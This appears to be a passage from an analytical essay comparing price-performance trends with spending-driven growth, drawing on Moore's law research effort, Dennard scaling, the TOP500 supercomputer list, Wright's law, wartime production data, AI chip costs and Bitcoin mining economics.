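Price-performance trends can also be brief. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to $10,000 in mid-2011, halving every five months, after laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. This fastest phase lasted less than four years, which is shorter than most of the railroad booms. From 2015 to 2022, the cost fell from about $1,200 to $500, halving roughly every five years.

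### The famous cases are the survivors

People remember computing and solar modules because their prices kept falling. A technology that got cheaper for six years and then stopped rarely appears in a chart. The best-known spending booms are biased the other way, since railroads and Apollo are famous partly for how abruptly they declined. A fair comparison would use technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

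In 1940, computing's record would have looked unpromising on such a list. Nordhaus finds that calculating machines had been improving by around 3 percent a year, probably about as fast as productivity in the whole economy, and that the best of them were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. Improvement sped up sharply around 1944.

We therefore can't use the table to estimate how likely a new price-performance trend is to last for decades. But selection doesn't explain why such a trend can last at all, when an equally steep spending surge can't.

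### What allows a long life

A price-performance trend can produce more total growth than any spending trend could, because buyers don't need larger budgets. At 1940s prices, the computing that $1 million bought in the early 2000s would have cost about $190 quadrillion, more than a thousand times what the world now produces in a year.

Lower prices also create new uses, which bring in money for the next improvement. An industry whose price halves every two years has to double its unit sales every two years to keep its revenue constant, so customers must keep finding new uses for its product. Calculators began as a niche good, and fewer than 1,000 existed when the industry took off in the 1870s. Manufacturers made 6,700 in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, mostly for adding up columns of figures in offices. Later machines calculated the paths of shells and forecast the weather, and their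 successors handle e-mail and medical scans. A good with only one use, like the weather bureau's computers, could saturate its market long before its technology stopped improving.

Finally, a new technique can take over from an old one. Among Nordhaus's machines, vacuum tubes appear from 1942 to 1961, separate transistors from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971 on. Each new technique arrived several years before the last machines of the old kind, so progress continued through the changeover, much as it did for the record energy of particle accelerators. Progress came closest to stalling in the 1970s, when the annual gain fell to about 25 percent. Nordhaus could not explain this slowdown, and gains were much faster over the next two decades.

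### The research and factories behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that Moore's law takes 18 times the research effort it took in 1971. They added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could hire. Research effort grew 6.8 percent a year until 2014, doubling about every ten years.

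The increase depends on what counts as chip research. It is eightfold if one uses companies' patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors, and 26-fold by a broader measure. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also assume that Moore's law never slowed. If it did, they overestimate how much each researcher achieved.

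Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, argues that it seems reasonable for doubling chip density to take more people than it once did. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1970 did. The comment also questions whether constant exponential growth is the right default. This is a fair objection to calling researchers less productive, but sustaining a doubling every two years still requires paying for a growing research effort.

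Moore's law is actually a favorable case. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, the growth rate depends on research effort and on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate = constant × research effort ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. It is about 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of density makes the next one about 15 percent harder (2^0.2 = 1.15). For corn yields, β is between 4.5 and 7.2, so a doubling would make further growth at least 20 times harder. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any growing technology for which the study estimates them. The best-known long-lived trend is therefore unusually easy to sustain, as one would expect if people remember the trends that lasted.

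Factories have become more expensive too. According to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and in 2021 Intel announced two new factories in Arizona for $20 billion. If transistors per chip quadruple while a factory's cost doubles, and the factory makes as many chips as before, its cost per transistor still halves. But fewer companies can afford to build these factories. More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and by the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did. Concentrating the industry's sales in fewer companies helped pay for the larger factories, but with only three left, further consolidation can add little.

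### If research effort stopped growing

In the same model, progress on Moore's law would continue if chip companies kept their research effort at its present level instead of increasing it. But each gain would make the next one harder, with no extra researchers to compensate.

Call the growth rate at the moment of the freeze *g*. Dividing by (level of technology)^β in the model means that, with constant effort, this quantity rises by the same amount every year. If density starts at 1, after *t* years it is

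density = (1 + β*g*t*)^(1/β)

and its growth rate has fallen to

*g* ÷ (1 + β*g*t*)

For chips, *g* is 0.35 a year, the continuous rate that doubles density every two years. β is 0.2, so β*g* is 0.07. The table shows density over 30 years.

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth in density per year | Doubling time at that rate | Density compared with the start | Density if effort had kept growing |
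|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 23% | 3.4 years | 14 | 33 |
| 20 | 16% | 4.8 years | 80 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 12% | 6.1 years | 290 | 36,000 |

If research effort stopped growing, the growth rate would halve after 14 years, or after 13 to 21 years using the other measures of research effort. The time is longer for measures that show the industry needed less extra research in the past, because it then loses less by doing without it. A freeze on buyers' budgets would remove the spending-driven part of growth at once.

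Cutting research, unlike freezing it, would lower the growth rate at once in the model, because the rate is proportional to research effort. If chip companies halved their research after a collapse in sales, density growth would drop from 42 to 19 percent a year. In practice, projects already under way would delay the effect. The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, both a freeze and a cut would slow growth less.

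The model includes no physical limits, so if effort stayed constant, density would keep rising forever, but more and more slowly. Real chips reached one physical limit in the mid-2000s.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30 percent smaller, twice as many fit on the same chip. If they also lower the voltage by 30 percent, the energy for each switch falls by about two thirds, because it depends on the transistor's size and the square of the voltage (0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34). Each transistor can also switch 40 percent more often, and at that speed it uses half as much power as before. The new chip therefore has twice as many transistors and runs 40 percent faster, but gets no hotter than the old one.

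Chipmakers could add more and faster transistors without producing more heat only if they lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. According to CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, this stopped working in the mid-2000s because lower voltages made transistors leak too much current and become unreliable. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only 30 percent with each shrink. A chip with twice as many transistors switching 40 percent faster would then give off twice as much heat, and even at the old speed it would give off 40 percent more.

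Clock speeds therefore stopped rising. More than a decade later, few processors ran much above 3.5 billion cycles a second (The Next Platform, 2019). Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processing cores on each chip, and later moved much of the work to specialized chips such as graphics processors. Doubling the clock speed had made almost any program run twice as fast, but doubling the number of cores helps only to the extent that programmers can divide the work among them. The work of training a neural network is very easy to divide, which is one reason AI developers suffered less from the change than most users.

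The cost of computing kept falling after Dennard scaling ended because other sources of improvement made up for the loss at first. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to about ten years later.

### What slowed the TOP500 list

The TOP500 list shows such a slowdown from the buyers' side. Published twice a year since 1993, it ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit results on a standard test, solving a large system of linear equations. Performance on the list grew about 1.9× a year until 2008. Growth slowed at the bottom of the list in 2008, and growth in the combined performance of all 500 machines slowed in 2013.

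The combined performance of the TOP500 list grew 1.41× a year between June 2013 and June 2026, from 223 petaFLOPS (TOP500's *Highlights*, 2013) to 18,740 petaFLOPS (TOP500's *Highlights*, 2026). At the old rate, the 2026 total would have been about 50 times higher. The performance needed to get onto the list grew even more slowly, by 1.29× a year.

Slower progress in chips or smaller increases in what people bought could have caused this. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) separated these two causes for new machines without accelerators such as graphics chips.

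| Annual growth | Before 2008 | 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per processor | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Processors per machine | 1.29× | 1.07× |
| Product of the two | 1.87× | 1.55× |
| Performance of the 500th machine | 1.91× | 1.55× |

Processors kept improving at the same rate because additional cores made up for stagnant clock speeds. Nearly all of the slowdown in total performance came from slower growth in the number of processors, which suggests that budgets had stopped growing. The slower growth continued long after the recession that began in 2007, which some people blamed for it at the time.

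In 2019, Strohmaier gave a different explanation, the end of Dennard scaling. Commercial buyers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, put off purchases or bought smaller systems when new ones no longer offered the improvement they expected. National laboratories have fairly stable annual budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought bigger machines. Their bigger purchases kept the total on its old trend until 2013, when they could no longer extend the wait between purchases.

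The two accounts are compatible because the number of processors in a machine depends on both the buyer's budget and the cost of each processor. Processors per machine could have grown 29 percent a year before 2008 because buyers spent more, or because each processor, with its share of cabling, cooling and electricity, became cheaper. If the end of Dennard scaling made processors more expensive to power and cool, the same budget would buy fewer of them, even though each was as fast as expected. The list doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to determine how much each cause contributed to the break.

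The period since the break is clearer, because the list reports many machines' power use, which is a rough guide to their size. *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* finds that the performance of the most powerful machines doubled every 2.3 years between 2009 and 2019, and their performance per watt every 2.1 years. Their power use therefore hardly changed, and efficiency accounted for all the growth.

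The fastest supercomputers of 2013 and 2026 show a similar pattern. China's Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 petaFLOPS on 17.8 megawatts in 2013, and LineShine, in Shenzhen, reaches 2,198 petaFLOPS on 42.2 megawatts in 2026. Performance doubled six times in those 13 years. Higher performance per watt accounts for 4.8 of the doublings, or 79 percent of the growth, and additional power accounts for the other 1.2. This is nearly the reverse of the split in AI training compute.

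The limited evidence on spending is consistent with this. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) quotes two market researchers who expected spending on supercomputer servers to grow 4.7 and 5.8 percent a year. At those rates, higher spending would account for only about 15 percent of the growth in the TOP500 list's total performance since 2013. These were forecasts, though, and Feldman found no definitive cause for the slowdown. Limited power probably contributed, since a center already using all the electricity its building can supply has to build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips.

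The list has thus behaved much like a spending-driven trend after spending levels off. Growth fell by about half, measured in doublings per year, then continued for 13 years at a rate close to that of price-performance. Leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year over part of the same period, using many of the same chips, because their owners nearly doubled their spending each year.

The latest lists are harder to interpret. Each edition used to contain about 190 new machines. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 in November 2025, and TOP500 (2026) reports only 27 a year later, the fewest ever. Some owners of large machines don't submit results, so the drop doesn't prove that people are buying fewer of them. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number to AI data centers,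 which are taking much of the new hardware. If so, the surge in spending on AI data centers is now slowing the efficiency-driven growth of other supercomputers.

### How fast each trend uses up its budget

Chip research needs more money every year, so price-performance trends differ from spending surges only in how fast spending grows, but that difference is very large. A training budget growing 2.7× a year doubles about 15 times as often as the research effort behind Moore's law did.

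In the earlier example, such a budget went from 0.1 to 3 percent of output in 3.5 years. Research that starts at 0.1 percent and grows as fast as chip research did would take about 50 years to reach 3 percent, if researchers' wages keep pace with output per worker and the workforce stays the same size. Chip companies would probably reach physical limits, or have too few customers to pay for the research, well before then.

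## When spending itself lowers costs: Wright's law

Buyers indirectly pay for research, but they may also lower costs more directly, because manufacturers tend to get better at making a product as they make more of it. If so, price-performance depends partly on how much people have already bought, and a ceiling on spending would slow improvements in price-performance as well as growth in spending.

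Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the classic evidence in 1936. The average labor cost of an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time the number built doubled. The general form is now known as Wright's law:

unit cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

Cumulative production is everything made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* determines how fast costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so the percentage saved per doubling is

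learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*w*)

A learning rate of 20 percent means *w* is about 0.32. If the 100th airplane costs $1 million, the 200th costs $800,000, the 400th $640,000 and the 800th $512,000. Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times as many airplanes, and cutting it tenfold takes almost 1,300 times as many. A factory that builds 100 airplanes a year needs one year to get from the 100th to the 200th, two more to reach the 400th and four more to reach the 800th, so its costs fall more and more slowly unless it raises its annual output.

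*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright looked only at better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. According to Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012), Wright proposed three explanations for his result and was careful not to call it a learning curve. Later researchers have applied the law to whole industries and to goods whose designs keep changing.

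### Why Wright's law and Moore's law fit equally well

If cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law makes cost fall exponentially over time. Suppose cumulative production doubles *n* times a year. After *t* years,

cost = starting cost × 2^(−*w* × *n* × *t*)

With a 20 percent learning rate and one doubling of cumulative production a year, cost falls 20 percent a year. This fits the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Nobody could tell from the cost record alone whether the decline came from experience or from something that advances with time.

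Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including aluminum, beer and memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For every possible starting year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data only and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. Forecast accuracy varied only about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies.

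The two laws performed alike because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues also calculated the *w* that each technology should have if this exponential growth alone explained the match, and the results were very close to the measured values. They couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of time in the data, so a formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

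Ups and downs in production are of limited help in telling Wright's law from Moore's law, because cumulative production smooths them out. If output has long grown 50 percent a year, cumulative production also grows 50 percent a year. If output then stays flat for a year, cumulative production still rises 33 percent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws again and found that, in the vast majority of cases, their forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

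The laws give clearly different forecasts only if production growth changes a lot for a long time, as it would if spending reached a ceiling. Nagy and colleagues had few such cases, since annual output rarely fell much in their data. The good record of Wright's law therefore comes almost entirely from growing industries, and is weak evidence about what happens when growth stops.

The test results could also reflect economies of scale, such as the lower unit costs of a larger factory. A formula based on annual rather than cumulative production forecast costs only somewhat less accurately, with most of the difference over short periods. Nagy and colleagues concluded that economies of scale probably account for much of the predictability.

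### What a spending ceiling does to costs

Suppose for the moment that Wright's law holds exactly and that nothing except experience lowers costs. Annual production is spending divided by unit cost. When spending grows, production grows too, which lowers the unit cost, so the same money buys still more. If spending grows at a steady rate, the result is

doublings of price-performance = doublings of spending × *w* / (1 − *w*)

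With a 20 percent learning rate, each doubling of spending brings 0.47 doublings of price-performance. If buyers double their spending every year, price-performance grows 39 percent a year, so they get 2.8 times as much as the year before. Splitting this trend in the usual way would attribute 32 percent of the growth to efficiency, even though all of the growth depends on rising spending.

Now suppose that spending stops growing and stays level after inflation. Manufacturers keep gaining experience, but at a constant budget each further doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last. If *s* is the continuous growth rate of spending before the ceiling (0.69 for a doubling every year), then *t* years later

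price-performance = (1 + *s* × *t*)^(*w* / (1 − *w*))

measured relative to its level when spending stopped growing.

| Years after spending levels off | Growth in price-performance per year | Price-performance compared with the start | If spending had kept doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 21% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 4% | 2.7 | 27 |

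Once spending reaches its ceiling, the growth rate of price-performance halves in 1/*s* years, which is 1.44 times as long as spending used to take to double. Efficiency gains therefore fade sooner if spending had been growing faster. The halving takes about 17 months in the table, but would take one year if spending had grown 2.7× a year.

In the model of chip research, by contrast, the growth rate took 14 years to halve when research effort was held constant. So the extent to which a spending ceiling slows technical progress in the first few years depends heavily on whether production itself lowers costs or mainly pays for research.

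### When lower prices raise revenue

Learning can also help pay for further growth. If a manufacturer cuts its price by 20 percent, revenue rises only if unit sales grow by more than 25 percent (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1 percent. As prices fall, revenue rises if the elasticity is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1.

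An elasticity above 1 isn't enough to keep revenue growing exponentially. Each price cut raises sales, and the added experience permits another price cut, but growth slows unless the elasticity is at least 1/*w*. With a 20 percent learning rate, that threshold is 3.1. Between 1 and 3.1, steady exponential growth needs outside help, such as new uses for the product, subsidies or technical progress in other industries. Above 3.1, growth would accelerate until customers had all they wanted or producers ran out of materials.

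Solar modules met the first condition easily. Between 1976 and 2019, their price per watt fell 280-fold, but annual sales rose from less than a megawatt to more than 100,000 megawatts, so annual revenue grew more than 350-fold. If lower prices alone had caused the growth in sales, the elasticity would have been at least 2.

The true elasticity was probably lower than these figures imply, because governments subsidized solar power and demand for electricity grew. Subsidies often come first in energy technology. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's power sector, assumes that new technologies need public research funding and subsidies to become competitive. Once they are cheap enough, sales and learning can reinforce each other in an "avalanche effect". The model uses S-shaped growth curves, so this growth ends as the new technology fills its market.

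### Separating experience from everything else

Solar modules show why measuring the effect of experience is difficult. More production can lower costs, but lower costs also lead people to buy more, which raises production.

An experience curve can appear even when experience has no effect on cost. Suppose discoveries in other industries lower a product's cost by 20 percent a year, and the elasticity of demand is 2. Production then grows 56 percent a year and doubles about every 19 months, and the cost falls 29 percent with each doubling. A researcher who plotted cost against cumulative production would find a perfect fit and a learning rate of 29 percent. A government that subsidized the product because of this curve would increase production, but would not make the product any cheaper to produce.

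Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by Nordhaus to show the general problem. In a market that grows exponentially, the slope of the experience curve is

measured *w* = (*a* + *b* × *d*) / (*a* × *ε* + *d*)

Here *a* is the rate at which costs fall for outside reasons, *b* is the true effect of experience, *d* is the growth in demand from causes other than price, and *ε* is the elasticity. The measured *w* equals *b* only if *a* is zero. Researchers can try to control for outside progress by adding a time trend, but cumulative production usually follows such a trend so closely that the estimates of the two effects become unstable.

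Separating the effects requires demand that doesn't depend on price and production that doesn't simply grow exponentially. American military production in World War II nearly met both conditions. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the war, and a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose enormously, then leveled off or fell as the fighting changed.

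Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September, and had dropped steeply by the following spring. Labor hours per car kept falling almost continuously, so larger monthly output can't have been the only cause. By contrast, an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing after output shrank. Lafond and colleagues report that this result doesn't hold across their data.

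They assembled three datasets, one of which relied on a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. The table shows their estimates with both experience and a time trend included. I have not converted the monthly trend to an annual one.

| Data | Measure of cost | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Fall in cost from the time trend | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
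| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Hours of labor | 14% | 2.2% a month | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost | 4% | 0.4% a month | 60% |
| Seven branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 7% | 0.4% a month | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to lower costs, so Wright's law on its own would exaggerate the effect of experience.

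The result for labor hours is the most reliable, though most of those series are for aircraft, where Wright found his law. New machinery may also account for some of the drop in hours. The result for contract prices is weak, because the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. Other plausible assumptions about how much factories had made before the war often raise the time trend's share, but not above about 70 percent.

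"Experience" in these estimates can stand for anything that grows with production, including research and perhaps the pressure to meet demand with too little capacity. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, used shifts in the military's need for different kinds of aircraft to isolate the effect of demand on productivity. Higher demand raised productivity mainly at plants that were already short of capacity, which improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. If shortages drive such improvements, the improvements could slow soon after demand levels off, even while cumulative production is still rising.

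### How much of this applies to AI chips

The evidence that making more AI chips makes them cheaper is thin. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Combined with price-performance growth of 49 percent a year, this gives a learning rate of 26 percent. But this does not show that production lowered costs, because any two exponential trends produce a learning rate, and cheaper computing is one reason that companies buy more of it.

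A single chip design is closer to what Wright studied. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, cumulative sales of Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 rose about twentyfold between mid-2023 and mid-2025, while the price fell 18 percent after inflation, or only about 5 percent per doubling of cumulative sales. Even that decline may have little to do with experience, since the price includes Nvidia's profit and newer chips were competing for the same buyers by 2025. Nvidia's production costs could also have fallen faster than its price.

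Most of the improvement came from new generations of chips. Epoch AI names better chip architectures, denser transistors and lower-precision arithmetic as the most important recent advances. None of these came from a factory getting better at making the same product. Designers surely learn from earlier chips, but this differs from the learning in the wartime data, which came mostly from fixed designs.

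For chip manufacturing in general, the evidence is better. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies to sell. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip buyers between 2004 and 2019 and estimated costs from prices, allowing for competition, wages and chip quality. The learning rate depends on whose experience counts:

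| Experience included | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A country's foundries making the same generation of chips | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also their other generations of chips | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also foundries in other countries | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

A foundry learns about seven times as much from one more unit of its own output as from a unit made abroad. But output abroad is often more than seven times the foundry's own, so it also learns a great deal from others. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that chip designers and equipment makers such as ASML carry knowledge from one foundry to another.

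The higher estimates depend partly on latecomers charging less than the pioneers from the start. For example, when Chinese foundries began selling one generation of chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries did when they began. Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of the gap to learning from the pioneers, but they can't rule out that China subsidized early production. Their data also end before the AI boom and exclude memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip.

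If the highest estimate is right, AI chips benefit from experience gained by making chips for other buyers. The companies that make AI chips and their memory also make chips for phones, cars and game consoles. A ceiling on AI spending would leave those sales in place, so growth in the industry's total experience would slow less than growth in AI chip production. This effect shrinks as AI takes a larger share of what the factories make.

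Rapid growth in AI spending is raising some costs. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, reports that the price of high-bandwidth memory could more than double in 2027. The chipmaker TSMC plans to charge up to 10 percent more from the start of 2027, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*. More expensive materials similarly raised the cost of solar power for several years in the 2000s. Industry experts considered this a brief departure from the trend, and module prices later fell steeply. If AI spending leveled off, shortages would probably ease, and the resulting drop in prices could hide a slowdown in learning for a while.

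The wartime results give a rough idea of how large that slowdown could be. If experience accounts for half of the 49 percent annual growth in AI chips' price-performance and outside progress for the other half, then added capacity doubling every nine months implies a learning rate of 14 percent. If spending then stopped growing, price-performance growth would decline toward 29 percent a year. It would stay above the outside rate of 22 percent because buyers could still get more chips for the same money as prices fell, adding to experience.

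If outside progress accounts for 33 to 60 percent of the total, as in the wartime range, growth would decline toward 20 to 34 percent a year. These figures assume that outside progress continues unchanged. If part of it depends on research that AI chip sales now pay for, growth would eventually fall further, though probably over many years.

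## Bitcoin mining: a computing buildout tied to a price

Bitcoin miners have already been through several periods in which the money for computing stopped growing. Their combined revenue is public, changes every day and doesn't increase when they buy more machines, so it is unusually easy to see how their computing buildout responds to the money available.

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Its users' computers keep a shared record of payments and add a new block of payments about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner's machine has to find a number that gives a small enough result when a fixed formula scrambles it with the block's data. Nobody knows a better method than guessing. The first miner to succeed receives a set number of new coins, plus the fees that users attached to their payments. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the puzzle's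 difficulty to keep blocks arriving about every ten minutes. If miners doubled their machines, they would find blocks twice as fast for about a week. Then the difficulty would double, and the machines together would earn only as many coins as before.

Hashrate is the total number of guesses all the machines make per second. At the end of November 2026 it was about 1,039 exahashes per second (EH/s), according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). One exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses, or a million terahashes (TH).

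### How much hashrate the revenue can support

A miner with one unit of hashrate earns the whole network's revenue divided by total hashrate. Mining pays as long as that is more than the unit costs to run. Setting the two equal gives

break-even hashrate = daily revenue in dollars ÷ daily cost of one unit of hashrate

Anyone can buy a machine and start mining, so hashrate tends toward the break-even level. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) models miners as joining when hashrate is below that level and leaving when it is above.

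Miners receive 3.125 new coins per block, or 450 a day at 144 blocks a day. Bitcoin traded at $44,600 on December 6, 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), so a day's new coins were worth $20.1 million. Fees recently added 0.6 percent, for a total of $20.2 million a day.

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives the specifications of two Bitmain machines, from which the electricity cost can be calculated. The newer one, the S21 XP, makes 270 trillion guesses a second on 3,645 watts, or 13.5 joules per terahash. One TH/s therefore uses 0.324 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 1.62 cents at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dividing $20.2 million by 1.62 cents gives about 1,250 million TH/s, or 1,250 EH/s. The table repeats the calculation for the older S19K Pro, for more expensive electricity and for a bitcoin price of $126,000, close to the record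 of October 2025.

| Machine | Joules per terahash | Electricity price per kWh | Break-even hashrate at $44,600 | Break-even hashrate at $126,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S21 XP | 13.5 | 5 cents | 1,250 EH/s | 3,520 EH/s |
| S21 XP | 13.5 | 7 cents | 890 EH/s | 2,520 EH/s |
| S19K Pro | 23 | 5 cents | 730 EH/s | 2,070 EH/s |
| S19K Pro | 23 | 7 cents | 520 EH/s | 1,480 EH/s |

At the current hashrate of about 1,039 EH/s, only the newer machine on cheap electricity still earns more than its electricity costs. At the record price, all four cases were comfortably profitable, yet hashrate was only around 1,100 EH/s. Anyone buying a new machine also has to earn back its purchase price. If a machine costs $15 per TH/s and lasts four years, that adds about one cent per TH/s per day, and the first figure in the table drops from 1,250 to 760 EH/s. At today's revenue, it therefore makes sense to keep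 running efficient machines but not to buy more.

### Machines and money since 2013

Finding a block takes on average 2³² guesses multiplied by the difficulty, so dividing that number by 600 seconds gives the hashrate for any date. The hashrate was about 21 TH/s at the start of 2013 and has since grown almost 50-million-fold, or 25.5 doublings.

Nobody has complete records of what miners spent, but revenue can stand in for spending because, if anyone can start mining, revenue should roughly equal cost in the long run. Prat and Walter (2021) support this approximation, finding that miners invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment and kept only limited profits. Efficiency here means hashrate per dollar of revenue. The table divides the period at October 2014, by which time nearly all miners had switched to chips made only for mining.

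| Period | Doublings of hashrate | From money | From efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to October 2014 | 13.5 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| October 2014 to December 2026 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Whole period | 25.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

Money accounts for about a third of the growth in Bitcoin's computing power, and efficiency for two thirds. In AI training compute, by contrast, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. The Bitcoin shares depend somewhat on the end date, because bitcoin's price has just collapsed. Ending at the record price of October 2025 would raise money's share to 40 percent. Adjusting for inflation would move about half a doubling from money to efficiency.

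Efficiency doubled 8.7 times in 21 months during the first period, and 8.2 times in 12 years during the second. Early miners used the processors in their own computers, then graphics chips from mid-2010, and reprogrammable chips a year later. From 2013 they moved to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which only calculate bitcoin's formula.

Estimates in Prat and Walter's *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (2018) can be used to work out roughly how much the switch to ASICs lowered the cost of hashrate. They put the cost of one TH/s, including its future electricity, at $5.6 million in April 2011 and $1,825 in October 2014. They also estimate that the hashrate a dollar could buy grew 3.3× a year while miners used graphics chips and 2.1× a year once they used ASICs. If costs fell at the earlier rate until the end of January 2013, they then fell about 350-fold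 in the next 20 months. At either of the two annual rates, they would have fallen only three- to sevenfold in that time. The switch itself therefore cut the cost roughly 50- to 100-fold, a gain that could happen only once.

Even the ASICs' early progress came partly from catching up with existing chip technology. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's *The Accelerator Wall* compares mining ASICs introduced between late 2012 and mid-2016. Guesses per second for each square millimeter of chip rose 510-fold, but better transistors account for 307-fold and better design for only 1.7-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, there would have been fewer than two doublings in that time. The first ASICs came from old, cheap production lines, and their designers then moved through a decade of chip generations in a few years. By September 2014, CoinDesk was reporting that most miners already used the most advanced chips available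 and that progress was slowing. Since the formula never changes, engineers have few other improvements to find. One well-known trick, ASICBoost, gave a one-time gain of 20 percent.

Recent progress is much slower. Bitcoin Index's *The ASIC Efficiency Plateau* reports that efficiency improved 70 percent from 2016 to 2020 and 54 percent from 2020 to 2026. These figures make sense only as reductions in energy per guess, which would mean that guesses per joule grew 35 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second. The blog isn't a strong source, and its second figure seems to rest on the S21 XP, which dates from 2024. Bitmain has since announced water-cooled machines that use less than 10 joules per terahash, and counting those would raise the recent rate to about 20 percent a year. That is still well below the 49 percent a year for AI chips, though the AI figure measures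 performance per dollar, not per joule.

### Does hashrate follow the price?

In Prat and Walter's model, miners wait to buy machines until revenue per unit of hashrate reaches a threshold. They wait because they can't undo the purchase, since an ASIC is useless for anything else. Suppose the threshold is $100 a day for each petahash per second (PH/s, a thousand TH/s), and a network of 1,000 PH/s earns $80,000 a day. Each PH/s earns $80, so nobody buys. If the coin price rises by half, each PH/s earns $120, and miners add machines until the network reaches 1,200 PH/s and each PH/s earns $100 again. If the price then halves, each PH/s earns only $50. Miners stop buying, but they keep running their machines as long as the revenue covers the cost of electricity.

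The threshold falls over time because machines get cheaper and use less power. In the model, each day's hashrate is the higher of the previous day's hashrate and the level at which revenue per unit of hashrate equals the current threshold.

Prat and Walter tested this on daily data from April 2011 to January 2013 and from October 2014 to March 2017, leaving out the switch to ASICs. They fitted only the starting threshold and how fast it fell, then used actual revenue to simulate the hashrate, without correcting the simulation along the way. The simulation closely tracked the hashrate's long-run path in both periods. The model also forecast the later part of the second period well from the earlier part alone. The first period was less informative, because revenue per unit rarely reached the threshold.

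The model's short-run predictions were wrong when the price jumped 30 percent or more in a day, because manufacturers needed time to build and deliver machines. It also doesn't allow hashrate to fall, which became a serious omission after the drops of 2018 and 2021. *Bitcoin mining and electricity consumption* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2021) added the option to shut machines down. To keep the mathematics manageable, it assumed that miners retire the same fraction of old and new machines, although in practice they retire the old ones first. In this model, mining's electricity use can't grow indefinitely, because its ratio to revenue stays within a range.

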